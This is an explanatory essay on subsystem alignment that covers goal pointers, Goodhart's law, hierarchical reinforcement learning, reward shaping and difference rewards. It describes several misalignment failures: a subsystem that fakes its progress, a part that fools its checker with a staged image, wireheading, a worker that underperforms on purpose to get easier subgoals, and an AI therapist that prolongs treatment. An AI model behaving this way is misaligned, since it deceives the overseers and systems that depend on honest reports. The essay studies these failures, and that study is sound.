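# Pointers to values inside an agent: how subsystems can refer to a goal they do not carry in full

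## Why a part cannot carry the whole goal

A pointer is something held by one part of an artificial agent that refers to a goal stored or defined elsewhere, without containing that goal in full. For example, the instruction "build the stairs to fit the plan" points to a plan that someone else holds. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant described the difficulty with such references in *Subsystem Alignment* (2018) and again in a longer paper, *Embedded Agency* (2019). An agent that solves hard problems has to divide the work among its parts, and each part needs something to work towards. The agent's entire goal is too much to hand over, so each part gets something smaller and may end up serving that at the expense of the agent's goal.

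An agent here is anything that chooses actions for their outcomes. Theorists usually write an agent's goal as a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A subsystem is a part of the agent that does some of its computing and can be described as having its own task, such as the route planner in a delivery robot. The whole-system goal is the goal of the agent as a whole, which for the robot is to deliver parcels undamaged and on time.

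### The house and the stairs

Demski and Garrabrant start from the observation that no single step of computing amounts to thinking, so an intelligent system has to consist of parts that are not themselves intelligent. Their example is an agent that builds houses and might give the stairs to a subsystem. If the subsystem's only goal is stairs, it has reason to take floor space from the bedrooms and money from the roof. Demski and Garrabrant therefore want the subgoal to "point back" to the main goal, so that stairs count only in the context of houses. Giving the subsystem the agent's whole goal would supply that context, but the agent would then contain a second house-builder.

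Let s be a design for the stairs, r a design for everything else, and u(s, r) the utility of the finished house. The right stairs are the ones for which the maximum of u(s, r) over all r is highest, meaning the stairs that allow the best house. To score even one staircase properly, the subsystem must find the best design for the rest of the house, which is the work the agent was trying to divide. With a thousand possible staircases and a million possible designs for the rest, an exhaustive comparison takes a billion evaluations, as many as designing the whole house from scratch.

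Suppose instead that the agent settles on a provisional r and gives the subsystem a few facts about it: the height between floors, the width of the hall, and a budget. A thousand evaluations are now enough. But the subsystem has only these facts to work from, so it lacks anything the agent did not think to include.

Demski and Garrabrant give three reasons why anyone would end up with an agent whose parts work against one another: subgoals, pointers and search. Subgoals are needed because dividing a task may be the only efficient way to solve it. In their example, an agent that wants to save the world starts a sub-agent that only tries to make money, and the sub-agent may propose plans that look like ordinary business but destroy the world for a larger profit. Pointers are needed because a subsystem meant to reduce the problem can hardly carry the whole system's goal. Search is needed when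 a designer doesn't know how to divide a problem any further and has to try out candidate programs, some of which may turn out to be optimizers with their own objectives.

This kind of conflict can also arise in a formal model. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats a neural network as a collection of subagents, each with its own utilities, and combines their outputs using weights. For some collections, no choice of positive weights leaves every subagent strictly better off. This theorem does not establish whether a given trained network contains such subagents.

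### Goodhart's law

The stair-builder's brief is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one wants. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what one wants once somebody optimizes it. Charles Goodhart, writing on monetary policy in 1975, argued that an observed statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it "for control purposes". The more familiar wording is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with this wording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

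Several different things go by this name. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so whoever picks the highest scores also picks lucky noise. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will find them somewhat worse than their height had promised.
- Extremal: optimization pushes the world into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as when the wind blows harder than a wind gauge can register.
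- Causal: someone acts on the proxy and the goal does not follow. Carrying an umbrella does not bring rain, and a teacher who alters the grades has taught nobody anything.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the proxy. The stock example is the (perhaps legendary) bounty on cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

A subsystem that falsifies its own progress report is an example of the last kind, adversarial failure, because its goal differs from that of the agent that set the measure. Demski and Garrabrant add that the four kinds of failure tend to appear at increasing levels of optimization power, with regressional failure first and adversarial failure last. A proxy that has worked under weak optimization may therefore fail under stronger optimization.

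*Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper by Neth, examines a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020 of what happens when a proxy leaves out part of the true goal. In the model, a state of the world is a list of features. True utility depends on all of them, the proxy depends on only some, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. Maximizing the proxy then drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, because any resources still used for those features could go to the ones the proxy includes.

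In Neth's worked example, true utility is the sum of two features, x and y. Neither can fall below zero, and 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. Neth calls the features happiness and beauty, but they could also be the quality of a house's stairs and the quality of the rest of the house. The best attainable point is x = y ≈ 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. A subsystem that maximizes only x, the stairs, ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of about 4.25. This makes the house worse if it started at (3, 3), with a total of 6, but slightly better if it started at (2, 2), with a total of 4.

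So the harm depends on the starting state. Neth's condition for it, Actual Balance, is that some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every attainable state that minimizes it is worse than today's. Any reasonably decent house seems to meet this condition. However, the result concerns the end point of optimization, not how soon things go wrong along the way.

Optimizing a proxy does not always backfire. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the error, and model optimization as keeping only the cases in which M exceeds a threshold that rises without limit. If goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the expected value of the goal keeps rising with the threshold, even though proxy and goal become uncorrelated among the remaining cases. They call this outcome benign. For example, if goal and error are independent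 and the goal has three times the variance of the error, the expected value of the goal settles at about three quarters of the threshold. In another case, the error takes extreme values comparatively often, mostly when the goal is low, and the expected value of the goal falls to zero, its minimum. Which case describes a given subsystem depends on the errors in its brief, and a designer who could measure those errors would have little need for the proxy.

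### Doing X and seeming to do X

The stair-builder also never observes the value of the finished house. It receives only a verdict from the rest of the agent, based on what the rest of the agent believes about the stairs. Better stairs improve the verdict, but so do stairs that only look better. If the subsystem's goal is a good verdict, it values the two equally and will choose whichever is easier to produce. Disguising a rotten tread would gain nothing if the goal were u itself, but the subsystem cannot carry u. Demski and Garrabrant's account therefore centres on how an agent can get a subsystem to do X, and not merely to "convince the wider system that I'm doing X", when it cannot hand over the entire goal.

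Demski and Garrabrant compare the problem of giving a subsystem a goal with the one faced by an agent that builds a more capable successor, or by people who build an AI system. Nobody can write down everything they value, so the successor, like the subsystem, must work from a reference. They ask for a "stable pointer", an indirect reference that does not encourage the successor to tamper with whatever holds the values, either by seizing its own reward signal (wireheading) or by changing the people whose values it is supposed to serve.

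A subsystem is like a successor agent only up to a point. A successor can use its greater ability to learn its predecessor's values, the more fully the better. If a subsystem did the same, it would defeat the purpose of having a subsystem, which is to work on a smaller problem. The subsystem need not be less skilled, and it may be far better at its narrow job than the parts that check its work.

### When one part outgrows another

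Demski and Garrabrant show what can follow from this with a deliberately crude design. An epistemic subsystem has accurate beliefs as its only goal, and an instrumental subsystem chooses actions and uses those beliefs to score its progress. While the two are evenly matched, the arrangement works, because the surest way for the instrumental subsystem to raise its score is to succeed. If the instrumental subsystem becomes much more capable, it can find actions whose main effect is on the beliefs. In the house-builder's case, it might hang a picture of a finished wall in front of the camera. The epistemic subsystem would then record a wall that doesn't exist, and the score would go up.

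In a comment on *Subsystem Alignment*, Rohin Shah argued that the flaw is instead that the believing part cannot observe what the agent is doing. If it knew about the picture, it would not be fooled by it. Letting the believing part observe the agent's actions works in the simple case, but it relies on that part being able to work out what each action is for, which becomes harder as the acting part becomes more inventive.

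The believing part can also be too strong. Asked how, Garrabrant replied that a part whose goal is to make the map match the territory could first adjust the map slightly to trick its readers into giving it more control, then use that control to make the territory easier to predict. A part that wants as little surprise as possible has reason to "destroy all the surprising things". He thought the scenario pretty unrealistic. David Manheim offered a more ordinary example, in which a self-driving car doesn't know whether hitting a pedestrian at 35 miles an hour is bad or very bad, and should not gather data by hitting one.

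Demski and Garrabrant concede that real agents are not neatly divided into two agents like these. The requirement they draw from the design is robustness to relative scale, which Garrabrant had named earlier the same year in *Robustness to Scale* (2018). A design has this robustness if it does not depend on its subsystems being about equally powerful. In Garrabrant's example, one part of a system suggests plans and another looks for faults in them. If only the suggester is strengthened, it may find plans that exploit the checker's blind spots. The problem is known in machine learning from generative adversarial networks, which train one network to produce convincing fakes and another to detect them. If either gets too far ahead, the training signal disappears. A design without this robustness may still be usable, but its builder needs a strong reason to believe that the parts will stay in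 balance.

### How far the problem reaches

Shah also made a more basic objection, that the argument seems to assume subsystems pursue their goals without limit. A subgoal can come with a time limit, a restricted set of actions, or a rule to use only normal methods. When he writes a post, he aims to make it good and hardly thinks of his larger goals, yet he does not polish every word forever. In the house example, a stair-builder that cannot touch the bedrooms cannot ruin them. Such limits considerably reduce the damage that Neth's model predicts, but choosing them well takes some knowledge of the whole goal.

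The blogger nostalgebraist doubted that ordinary engineering needs a new theory for this, because engineers routinely limit the harm from a mismatched objective by restricting what a component can output. One of his own models only chooses which items to show a user, and he thought that not much could go wrong even if a superhuman intelligence replaced it. Manheim answered that a subsystem which cannot receive the full objective has an incompletely defined goal, however intelligent it is. Both points can hold, because restricting a subsystem's outputs limits the harm from a gap between its goal and the whole system's without closing that gap. But a subsystem that writes software or negotiates contracts does not have such narrow outputs.

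Demski and Garrabrant allow that the problem may be manageable for subsystems that people design entirely, or for subgoals that an AI sets up explicitly. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) ask only for "sufficient" alignment between a subsystem's goals and higher-level goals, and among overlapping subsystems. They consider this equally important whether one entity or several independent ones run the subsystems. How much alignment is sufficient will vary by arrangement.

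### Four questions to put to each case

Managers and workers, reward signals, prices, brains and language models all involve some version of the stair-builder's problem, though it is described in very different terms. The four questions below, which do not appear together in any of the works above, allow these cases to be compared. The answers given are for the stairs example.

1. What does the part hold? A brief with a floor height, a hall width and a budget.
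2. Where does the full goal sit? In the part of the agent that plans the house, so far as anyone has spelled it out at all.
3. By what channel does the goal reach the part? Through the brief before work starts and through the verdict on the stairs afterwards.
4. Can the part alter the channel, or the referent, meaning the thing the pointer refers to? It alters the channel if it can disguise a bad tread before the inspection. It alters the referent if it can bring the planner round to wanting a house that is mostly staircase.

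## Managers and workers in hierarchical reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each step it is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, so a state can have a low reward but a high value, like waiting in the rain for a bus that is coming.

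Learning is slow when the reward comes only at the end of a long task because, as Thomas Dietterich explains in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000), information about the reward has to travel back along the whole path to the goal. Hierarchical reinforcement learning shortens the paths by splitting the agent in two. A manager picks a subgoal, such as a place to reach, and a worker chooses the individual actions and is rewarded for getting there. The subgoal and its reward are the worker's pointer to the main task, much as the brief was for the stair-builder. Here, however, both parts learn, and researchers can test the arrangement and measure the results.

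### Feudal reinforcement learning

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) describes a strict chain of command. Each manager sets tasks for its sub-managers, rewards or punishes them at its own discretion, and answers to a manager above it. Only the lowest level acts on the world. The design depends on two rules.

The first rule is reward hiding. A manager rewards a sub-manager for reaching the subgoal it was set, whether or not this helps with the manager's own task. A sub-manager that misses its subgoal gets no reward, even if it happens to achieve what the manager needed. The lower levels can therefore become competent at small tasks before the levels above have learned which tasks are worth setting.

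The other rule, information hiding, works in both directions. A sub-manager has no information about the task its manager is working on, and a manager has none about the choices its sub-manager made in carrying out an order. The manager needs only to be told whether the task succeeded and its approximate cost.

The sub-manager does not have to understand its orders at first either. Each order starts as an arbitrary symbol, and the sub-manager learns from its rewards which actions go with it. For Dayan and Hinton, an order's meaning to a sub-manager is how it influences the sub-manager's choices. "Go south" therefore refers to the southern region only because the manager rewards the sub-manager for arriving there.

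Dayan and Hinton tested the design on a maze of 32 by 32 squares. They divided the maze into quarters, divided each quarter again, and so on, with a manager for each region at each level. A manager could order a move to a neighbouring region or a search for the goal within the current one. They compared the design with standard Q-learning, which has no hierarchy and learns a value for each move in each square.

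The feudal system was slower at first, because it wasted many moves on orders that were impossible or badly timed, but it eventually learned to reach the goal much more quickly than the standard learner. When Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, the feudal system was again slower at first, because it kept searching the old place, and then faster, because it already knew how to get around the maze. Tests on mazes of several sizes suggested that the advantage arrives sooner on more complex tasks. Dayan and Hinton had made little effort to tune either system, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

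The way the maze was divided into regions also made the trained system go north from at least one square where south would have been better. Dayan and Hinton also recognized the stair-builder's dilemma. A sub-manager that knew its manager's task could sometimes do better by bypassing the manager, but giving every sub-manager that knowledge would defeat the purpose of the hierarchy. They were more worried that the agent's future course depends on details that a high-level manager cannot observe, which can make the manager's task insoluble.

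### Two kinds of optimality

Dietterich described precisely what such a hierarchy can lose. In his method, MAXQ, a programmer divides the task into subtasks in advance. Each subtask has a condition for ending, a list of permitted actions (which may include calling other subtasks) and a pseudo-reward, an extra reward used only during learning that expresses how desirable each way of ending is.

His main example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid. It must collect a passenger at one of four marked places and deliver the passenger to one of the same four. Each action has a reward of −1, and a delivery earns 20. There are 500 states (25 taxi positions × 5 passenger positions × 4 destinations). The subtask Navigate drives the taxi to a given place. Once it has its target, it only needs to distinguish the 25 taxi positions, since the route is the same with or without a passenger. The subtasks Get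 and Put, which collect and deliver the passenger, both use Navigate, so the agent has to learn to drive only once.

MAXQ also divides up the value of a state. Suppose the taxi is one move from the passenger, whose destination is seven moves further on. With the pickup and the set-down, the job takes ten actions, so the state is worth 20 − 10 = 10. MAXQ computes this as −1 for the drive to the passenger, −1 for the pickup that completes Get, and +12 for the delivery that completes the whole job. Navigate accounts only for the drive. The other two figures belong to the tasks above it and cover what remains to be done after the drive.

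Dietterich then distinguishes two standards of optimality. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest total reward of any policy the hierarchy allows. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. MAXQ's learning algorithm reaches only recursive optimality. Dietterich chose this weaker standard because it lets an agent solve a subtask without knowing its context and reuse the solution elsewhere. By his account, earlier researchers had not noticed the difference because their subtasks had only one way of ending.

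### One number per exit

A room with two doors shows the difference between recursive and hierarchical optimality. A robot has to leave the room and reach a charging point in as few steps as possible. Door A is 2 steps away and leaves 10 more to the charging point, while door B is 4 steps away and leaves 3. If the manager's order is only "leave the room", the worker takes door A, and the whole trip takes 12 steps. This is recursively optimal because door A is the quickest way out of the room. The hierarchically optimal choice is door B, which brings the total down to 7 steps.

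The manager can correct this by giving the worker a penalty at each exit equal to the number of steps that remain from there. The total is then 2 + 10 = 12 for door A and 4 + 3 = 7 for door B, so the worker picks B. The worker still has no information about where the charging point is, or even that there is one. It needs only one number per exit, and the same two numbers work from every other square in the room.

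The charges do not have to be exact. Since B is 2 steps further away, the worker chooses it whenever the charge for A exceeds the charge for B by more than 2, and the true difference is 7. A large enough error does change the choice: if the manager believes that door A leaves only 4 steps, the route through A seems to take 6 steps in total, and the worker takes this longer route. The worker cannot detect the error, because the charge is its only information about what lies beyond the door.

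Dietterich applies the same repair to his own maze, giving the doors values of −2 and −6. If the programmer guesses these values correctly and the worker has all the basic actions available, the recursively optimal policy is also hierarchically optimal. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin (1995) for finding the values, which starts with guesses, solves the subtasks, recomputes the values and repeats. It ends at a hierarchically optimal policy, though it can take longer than solving the undivided problem. The difficulty is the same as in scoring a staircase, because the exact value of a door depends on the best solution to everything after it. In his own experiments, Dietterich instead gave desired endings a pseudo-reward of 0 and all others a fixed penalty, such as −100, which worked well on the problems he tried.

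He also warns that a programmer can easily misdefine when a task ends. Suppose that, in the same maze, the task for the second room counts as finished when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back and forth between the two rooms forever.

One number per exit is enough only if the exit captures everything the worker did that matters later. If the robot can leave with or without a key that it will need, door A with the key and door A without it are separate exits and need separate numbers. For the stair-builder, every combination of floor space used and money spent would be a separate exit. The brief can stay short only when the subtask affects the rest of the work through a few quantities.

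### Rewards that do not change the best policy

Instead of giving a worker a separate goal, a designer can use reward shaping, which keeps the main reward and adds smaller rewards for progress. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which additions leave the best policy unchanged.

Many added rewards change which behaviour earns the most. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalize it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around its starting point. Toryn Klassen's slides on the paper (2016), which have the same title, illustrate the problem with a row of states. The reward is −1 for each ordinary step and 100 for the final move to the goal, and the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back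 loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. If it continues for long enough, it earns more than it would by reaching the goal.

The solution of Ng and colleagues is to give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to pay only for changes in potential. The extra reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If the potential rises by 3 with every state along the row and γ is 1, a step forward still gives a reward of 2, but a step back now gives −4. Going forward and back gives a total of −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

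The added rewards do not change which policy is best, because their intermediate terms cancel. With γ = 1, the extra rewards along a route are Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and so on. Their sum is the potential of the last state minus that of the first, which is the same for every route from a given start to the goal. When γ is below 1, matching terms are discounted equally and still cancel, and over an unlimited future the sum is −Φ(s₀). Every policy's value from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, so their ranking does not change. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best.

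Subgoals can be part of a potential. In one test that Klassen presents, an agent must pick up four flags in order before going to a final square, and its potential rises by a fixed amount with each flag. The flags guide learning, but the agent cannot get more reward by staying near one of them.

A wrong shaping potential is much less harmful than a wrong exit penalty. It may slow learning, but it leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas a wrong penalty can permanently send the worker through the wrong door. A shaped learner still receives the main reward and has to learn the whole task, so shaping makes the task easier to learn without dividing it into subtasks. As Klassen notes, the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, but knowing those values would mean having already solved the task.

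### Treating a means as an end

A very small mistake in a reward that lacks this form can do a lot of damage. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show this with a three-state example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, which Van Roy also teaches in his Stanford lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025). The mistake is to confuse an instrumental goal, which someone pursues for the sake of something else, with a terminal goal, which they want for itself. Suppose Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. An assistant that concludes she likes the taste will cook more vegetables, when she might have preferred a healthier ice cream.

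In the example, the agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0. Whenever it tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε and arrives at the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. There it can stay or move to the terminal goal, where it receives a large reward M before returning to the common state.

Let M be 100 and ε be 1/100. A full round then takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 100 − 1 = 99. That is about 0.97 per step, the best the agent can do. Suppose the reward function used in training contains a single error and gives 5 for the instrumental goal instead of −1. Under that function, a full round earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. The trained agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

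With these numbers, any reward above about 0.99 for the instrumental goal, well below 5, keeps the agent there, although the terminal goal is still worth 100. Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion with a number β. The mistaken reward is (1 − β)r + βV*, a mixture of the true reward r and the value V* under the best policy. Rescaling it or adding a constant makes no difference. Being at the instrumental goal is worth about 97 more than being in the common state, because the terminal goal's reward of 100 is only one step away, so a β of slightly over 2 percent is enough to trap the agent. They prove that any fixed β above zero, however small, traps the agent if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

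Such a mixture can arise when a system learns its reward function from people's choices between short stretches of behaviour. People consider where each stretch leads as well as the rewards within it, but the usual method assumes that they compare only the rewards. If they judge a stretch by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends, and each stretch is a single step, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. This is complete confusion (β = 1). In the three-state example with ε = 1/100, it traps the agent when M is above about 1.01.

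Something similar happened in experiments by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), discussed by Marklund and colleagues, that trained agents to play Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must use a ladder to get a key needed to finish the level, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained with a reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient would stop coming and the rewards would end, so the therapist might ask for one-minute exercises indefinitely.

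Their theorem covers only the three-state environment. They expect similar trouble wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and some valuable but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. A worker in MAXQ has some protection because its subtask ends when it reaches the subgoal, so it cannot collect the reward again by waiting. The agent in the example, by contrast, both collects the reward for the means and decides when to move on. But the endless loop between two rooms shows that badly chosen conditions for ending subtasks can recreate the trap between two subtasks.

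### Two recent systems

Designers still disagree about whether a worker should receive the main reward. In *S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026), it does not. Every few steps the manager picks a target position as a subgoal, and the worker's reward is higher the closer it gets to that target. The manager receives the main reward from the environment, plus a bonus for choosing subgoals that the worker reaches predictably. To calculate the bonus, a separate network predicts where the worker will end up for each subgoal and how widely those outcomes vary. If the worker sometimes fails to squeeze through a narrow doorway but always reaches a nearby hallway junction, the manager tends to choose the junction.

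Srivastava and Jerath tested S3 on three tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, training for 5 million steps and averaging over five runs. They report that it outperformed earlier hierarchical methods, and they expect a smaller advantage in environments without bottlenecks. To keep the bonus from changing the manager's best policy, they define it as a difference in potentials. But their potential depends on the chosen subgoal as well as the state, so the term left after the potentials cancel, −Φ at the start, varies with the first subgoal chosen. The learner has to add this term back when comparing subgoals, or the bonus can favour a safe subgoal over a useful one.

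*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the main reward to every level. It trains a single language model to act as both manager and worker. At each turn the model writes whether to keep the current subgoal or switch, then the subgoal in words, then an action. It divides a task such as cleaning a cup and putting it in a cabinet into the subgoals of finding the cup, cleaning it and putting it away. Using the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, HiPER succeeded on 97.4 percent of tasks in ALFWorld, a household simulated in text, and 83.3 percent in WebShop, a simulated shopping site. These are 6.6 and 8.3 percentage points above the best earlier method.

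HiPER ties subgoals to the main reward through the way it assigns credit. The credit for a subgoal is the total reward expected from the environment after choosing it, minus the total expected before the choice. Decisions to switch subgoals and individual actions are credited in the same way, so each part gets credit for what it adds. HiPER gives no separate reward for reaching a subgoal. If a HiPER agent told itself to leave the two-door room, its training would favour door B, because that route takes 7 steps instead of 12, however the subgoal was worded. Dayan and Hinton's sub-managers could learn from an order even when the order was a mistake. HiPER gives up this independence, because it values actions only for what they contribute to the final result.

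### What limits on the worker can do

The four questions from the stairs example have fairly clear answers for these systems. The worker holds a subgoal, sometimes with a reward value for each exit. The full goal is in the environment's reward. In the feudal system and in S3, only the top manager receives that reward, while in HiPER it trains every decision. The full goal reaches a feudal worker through its manager's orders and rewards. A worker in a maze cannot alter this channel, because the program that calculates its reward reads its position directly.

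A worker may still influence which subgoals it gets. The manager in S3 avoids subgoals that the worker reaches unreliably. If a worker were trained on its total reward across many subgoals, it could gain by performing erratically on the hard ones, because the manager would then give it easier ones.

Many of these workers already have the limits on time, actions and strategies that Shah proposed in his comment on Demski and Garrabrant's post. The worker in S3 has a fixed number of steps for each subgoal, and Navigate can drive the taxi but cannot pick anyone up. These limits cap the harm a bad subgoal can do, but they don't correct the subgoal. With a limit of three steps, the worker in the two-door room could reach only door A. Locking door A would help, but then the manager would have made the choice itself.

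A rule to use only familiar strategies is more promising. Shah suggested that he may judge new strategies by his overall goals, even while working on a subgoal. A worker could follow the same rule by using known methods freely and referring anything new to its manager. S3's preference for subgoals with predictable results is loosely similar.

Nostalgebraist's point about restricting a component's outputs also fits these examples, since a maze worker has only four possible moves. But the learners in the wrong door, circling bicycle and ladder examples were all weak, and none had falsified its rewards.

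These failures support Manheim's reply that the gap in a part's goal does not depend on how intelligent the part is. He granted that engineers can remedy regressional failures by estimating the true quantity behind a noisy score. But that works only once someone has defined the goal, and mistakes about cause and effect persist until someone finds the correct model. The order to leave the room omits the 10 steps beyond door A and contains no noise that engineers could remove.

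Another commenter, bfinn, suggested looking to business, since shareholders and managers have long tried to align the people below them. Manheim doubted that this would be enough, because theories of how to motivate employees usually assume that someone can express the goal as a good metric. Hierarchical reinforcement learning relies on the same assumption about the main reward. MAXQ can come close to the best policy for that reward, and a potential can leave the best policy unchanged, but neither shows whether the reward describes what anyone wanted.

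## Paying each part for what it adds to the whole

An agent can let a part choose its own actions, rather than set it a subgoal, and reward the part according to how those actions affect the whole system's goal. HiPER assigns credit for subgoals in roughly this way. The part needs no description of the goal, because it only has to learn which actions bring higher rewards. But another part of the agent must calculate those rewards, which could take as much computing as the original problem.

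An agent can often choose between two options without computing the full utility of either, because it only needs to know which is higher. If utility is a sum of terms and the choice affects only one of them, the other terms are the same for both options and cancel out. For example, someone choosing between two bus routes to work can ignore the state of her roof, however much she cares about it.

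In the house example, trying each of a thousand staircases with each of a million designs for the rest of the house took a billion evaluations. If u(s, r) were v(s) + w(r), a thousand evaluations of v would find the best staircase and a million evaluations of w would find the best design for the rest. The stair-builder could then use v as its only goal without loss.

This shortcut fails when the terms interact, so that the effect of one choice depends on another. For example, a flight of stairs is valuable only if there is a floor for it to reach.

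Shared resources also cause trouble, even if utility is a plain sum. In Neth's example, where 2^x + 2^y could not exceed 20, a part that maximized only x, the quality of the stairs, left nothing for y, the quality of everything else. The agent can prevent this by charging the part about 0.144 for each unit of the resource it uses. The part then maximizes x − 0.144 × 2^x, which is highest at x ≈ 3.32, the best choice for the house. The part needs no other information about the rest of the house, but someone has to find the right price first.

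### The difference reward

Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, proposed a payment that also works when the parts' choices interact. Let z stand for the actions of all the parts together, and G(z) for how well they achieve the whole-system goal. The difference reward for part i is

D_i = G(z) − G(z without i's contribution).

To calculate the second term, the agent replaces i's action with a fixed default, such as doing nothing, and leaves the other actions as they are. Wolpert and Tumer call the result the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

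The second term does not depend on what part i does, so if i changes its action while the other parts keep theirs, D_i and G change by the same amount. Any such change that raises D_i also raises G. This is true for every choice of default.

For example, let the value of a house be G = 10 × min(flights, floors) − flights − floors. Each floor the stairs reach adds 10 to the value, and each flight and each floor subtracts 1. Suppose the house has two floors and the stair-builder decides how many flights to build.

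| Flights | House value G | Payment of 1 per flight | Difference reward D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 17 |

The second flight of stairs adds 9 to the value of the house, and the third subtracts 1. A stair-builder paid per flight builds the third anyway. One paid D stops at two, without needing to know how many floors the house has.

The guarantee covers only one part changing at a time. Suppose another part decides the number of floors and also receives its difference reward. Three flights and three floors would be worth 24, but starting from two of each, either part would lose 1 by adding a third on its own. So both stay at two, and the value of the house stays at 16.

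Difference rewards also need not add up to the value of the house. With two flights and no floors, G is −2, so the part responsible for the floors earns 18 as well. The two rewards total 36, but the house is worth only 16. This is harmless if the rewards are only numbers used in training, but the agent could not pay them out of what the house earns.

A simpler scheme is to reward every part with the whole of G, which also rewards only actions that help, but this reward is noisy. If a thousand parts act at once, G goes up or down mostly because of the other 999, so each part gets little information about whether its own action helped. Wolpert and Tumer compare this to stock options, which work better in small companies than in large ones, where an employee can hardly see her work's effect on the share price. The difference reward removes much of this noise, because most of what the other parts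 do affects both terms equally.

Tumer and Wolpert (2003), in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, tested this on a collection of faulty measuring devices. Each device has a fixed error, and the task is to choose a subset whose errors average as close to zero as possible. One learning agent per device decided whether to include it. With 100 agents and 200 rounds, agents that were all rewarded with G had difficulty learning and did worse than a simple search. The best results came from a variant of the difference reward that subtracts the average of G over the actions the agent might have taken, instead of using one default action. With 1,000 agents, its advantage over the search reached a factor of twenty. The version with a fixed default didn't benefit in this way from having more devices. A reward therefore has to favour the right actions and also be easy to learn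 from.

### What the calculation costs

Difference rewards require computing G once with every part acting, then once with each part removed in turn. For a thousand parts, that makes 1,001 evaluations per round. If G is a sum, most of the terms may cancel, as in the choice of bus route. Wolpert and Tumer tested the method on a game in which players choose which nights of the week to visit a bar, and everyone enjoys an evening less if the bar is too empty or too full. G is the total enjoyment over seven nights. If the default is to stay at home, a player's difference reward depends only on attendance on the nights when that player went. Using a default in which the player attends a fraction of every night led to better results but requires attendance figures for all seven.

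The agent can also estimate the missing term. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes two such methods. In one, each part learns an approximate reward function and uses it to estimate what the reward would have been otherwise. In the other, COMA, a central network (the critic) learns to predict the total reward from any combination of actions. Both reduce the number of evaluations needed, but each part's credit is only as accurate as the learned estimate.

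Ordinary training of a single neural network credits each unit for its contribution with little extra computation. It calculates a gradient, which measures how the objective would change if one unit's output changed slightly and the other units' outputs stayed fixed. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (2015) proves, for one kind of network, that units trained this way optimize a difference reward, even though the training never computes the difference.

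Two language models that exchange written messages have no such gradient between them, because words cannot change by a small amount. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate the difference explicitly in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*. A Thinker writes some reasoning about a mathematics problem, and a Solver reads it and answers. The Thinker's credit is the score of the joint answer minus the score the Solver gets without the Thinker's message. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer −1, the Thinker gets 2 for a message that turns a wrong answer into a right one and 0 for a message that makes no difference. Under a shared reward, the Thinker would get the same credit for a useless message as for a decisive one whenever the Solver got the answer right.

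Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the Solver's solo score does not change the average direction in which the Thinker learns, as long as the Solver's solo answer does not depend on the message being judged. They could not treat the Solver the same way, because without it there would be no answer, so they reward it with a mix of the team's score and its solo score.

On MATH500, a standard set of problems, the difference reward raised the accuracy of four models by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points over a shared reward. On the smaller AMC23 set, three of the models gained 10 to 15 points and the fourth lost 12.5. With a different training algorithm and a fifth model, the shared reward led to higher accuracy on MATH500, 87.0 percent against 84.4. These are single runs, and the difference reward needs additional evaluations, so the case for it here is suggestive at best.

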